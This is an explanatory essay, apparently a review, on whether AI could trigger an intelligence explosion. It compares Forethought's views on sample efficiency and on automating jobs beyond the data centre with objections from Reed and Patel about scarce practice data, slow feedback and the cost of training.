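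Forethought thinks the tax would end once AI could learn well from little material. AI might then have an advantage with new techniques, since thousands of copies could practise one at once, while no person would have had long to practise it. The prediction that progress keeps accelerating depends on the tax staying about the same from one new technique to the next, but it could rise as AI research moves further from what people have written about.

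One reader of Forethought's essay suspected that an explosion might be impossible before AI has roughly human sample efficiency. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas are worth testing, and in a fast-moving field they have to develop it from few examples. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that AI could make up for its weak points with constant checking and a huge amount of thinking. That would take a lot of compute, which is limited when hardware is fixed.

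### From the data centre to other jobs

Forethought's plan for automating other jobs relies on the sample-efficient algorithm that Forethought expects AI to invent. Developers would have tested this algorithm mainly on digital tasks, so the plan can succeed only if the algorithm also works on other kinds of tasks.

A trained model often fails outside its training data, but learning algorithms have transferred better to new domains. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people use it to learn string theory. AI companies could also test for transfer. For example, they could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, try it on accounting software and *World of Warcraft*, and revise it until it worked on all of them.

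A learner can be efficient because it makes assumptions that suit only some tasks. EMPA learned simple games about as quickly as people because its designers had built in the kinds of rules that such games use. An algorithm that learned quickly for the same reason might not transfer to other kinds of tasks. Testing it on very different tasks would expose some of this specialization, but might miss the kind that matters only when dealing with people or physical objects.

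Collecting the data could be quick if people cooperated. A thousand workers in one job who recorded their screens and wore head cameras would produce more than 300 years of experience in four months. Companies may refuse to share data that gives them a competitive edge, but Forethought thinks many would share it to train a model that only they could use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

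*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this plan targets the wrong problem, because AI becomes good at what it can practise and most jobs give it nothing to practise on. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Training a model on this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. For tasks with no relevant data, even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would not help.

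Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is right. Even in programming, by Reed's account, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that one benchmark's automatic graders passed. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. If customers haven't yet seen the options, an AI can't work out which product they will choose, however long it thinks. Reed doubts that AI could even identify the best algorithm for learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

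This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything before it leaves the data centre, but a weaker one to Forethought's plan, which includes collecting real-world data afterwards. A new manager starts with no experience of the company and learns by working there. An AI with human sample efficiency could do the same, and many copies could pool what they learned. Reed's argument is strongest where feedback is slow. If a drug trial takes five years, even an AI that can learn everything from one trial has to wait five years for the result. Reed and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about how many valuable skills depend on slow feedback, and how much real-world practice AI would need before it could learn the other skills quickly.

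### Does AI need to learn like a person?

Much automation may not require human-level sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares current AI to someone who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense, since they could use the skill for only one career. But a trained model can be copied any number of times, so even very expensive training can pay for itself.

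Suppose, for illustration, that teaching a model one skill costs $10 million in expert examples and computation. If customers use the skill 100 million times, the training adds 10 cents to the cost of each use. If only one company needs it and uses it 1,000 times, the training adds $10,000 to each use. Better sample efficiency would therefore matter most for work that is rare, is specific to one employer, or changes before the training has paid for itself.

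Most jobs probably mix both kinds of work. Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in a model's training data. He would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026, because AI makes their work more valuable. He says the AI companies plan to handle jobs like these by first automating AI research, then having the resulting AI solve sample efficiency.

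Patel asks whether AI that learns inefficiently can find a more efficient way to learn, and leaves the answer to a later essay. Nothing in principle prevents it, but in the tests so far AI has not invented a training method as good as a recent human one. If AI can't do this soon, it could still automate common work and speed up research on familiar methods. But jobs that depend on rare or changing knowledge would take longer to automate, because companies would have to keep collecting large amounts of data for each one.
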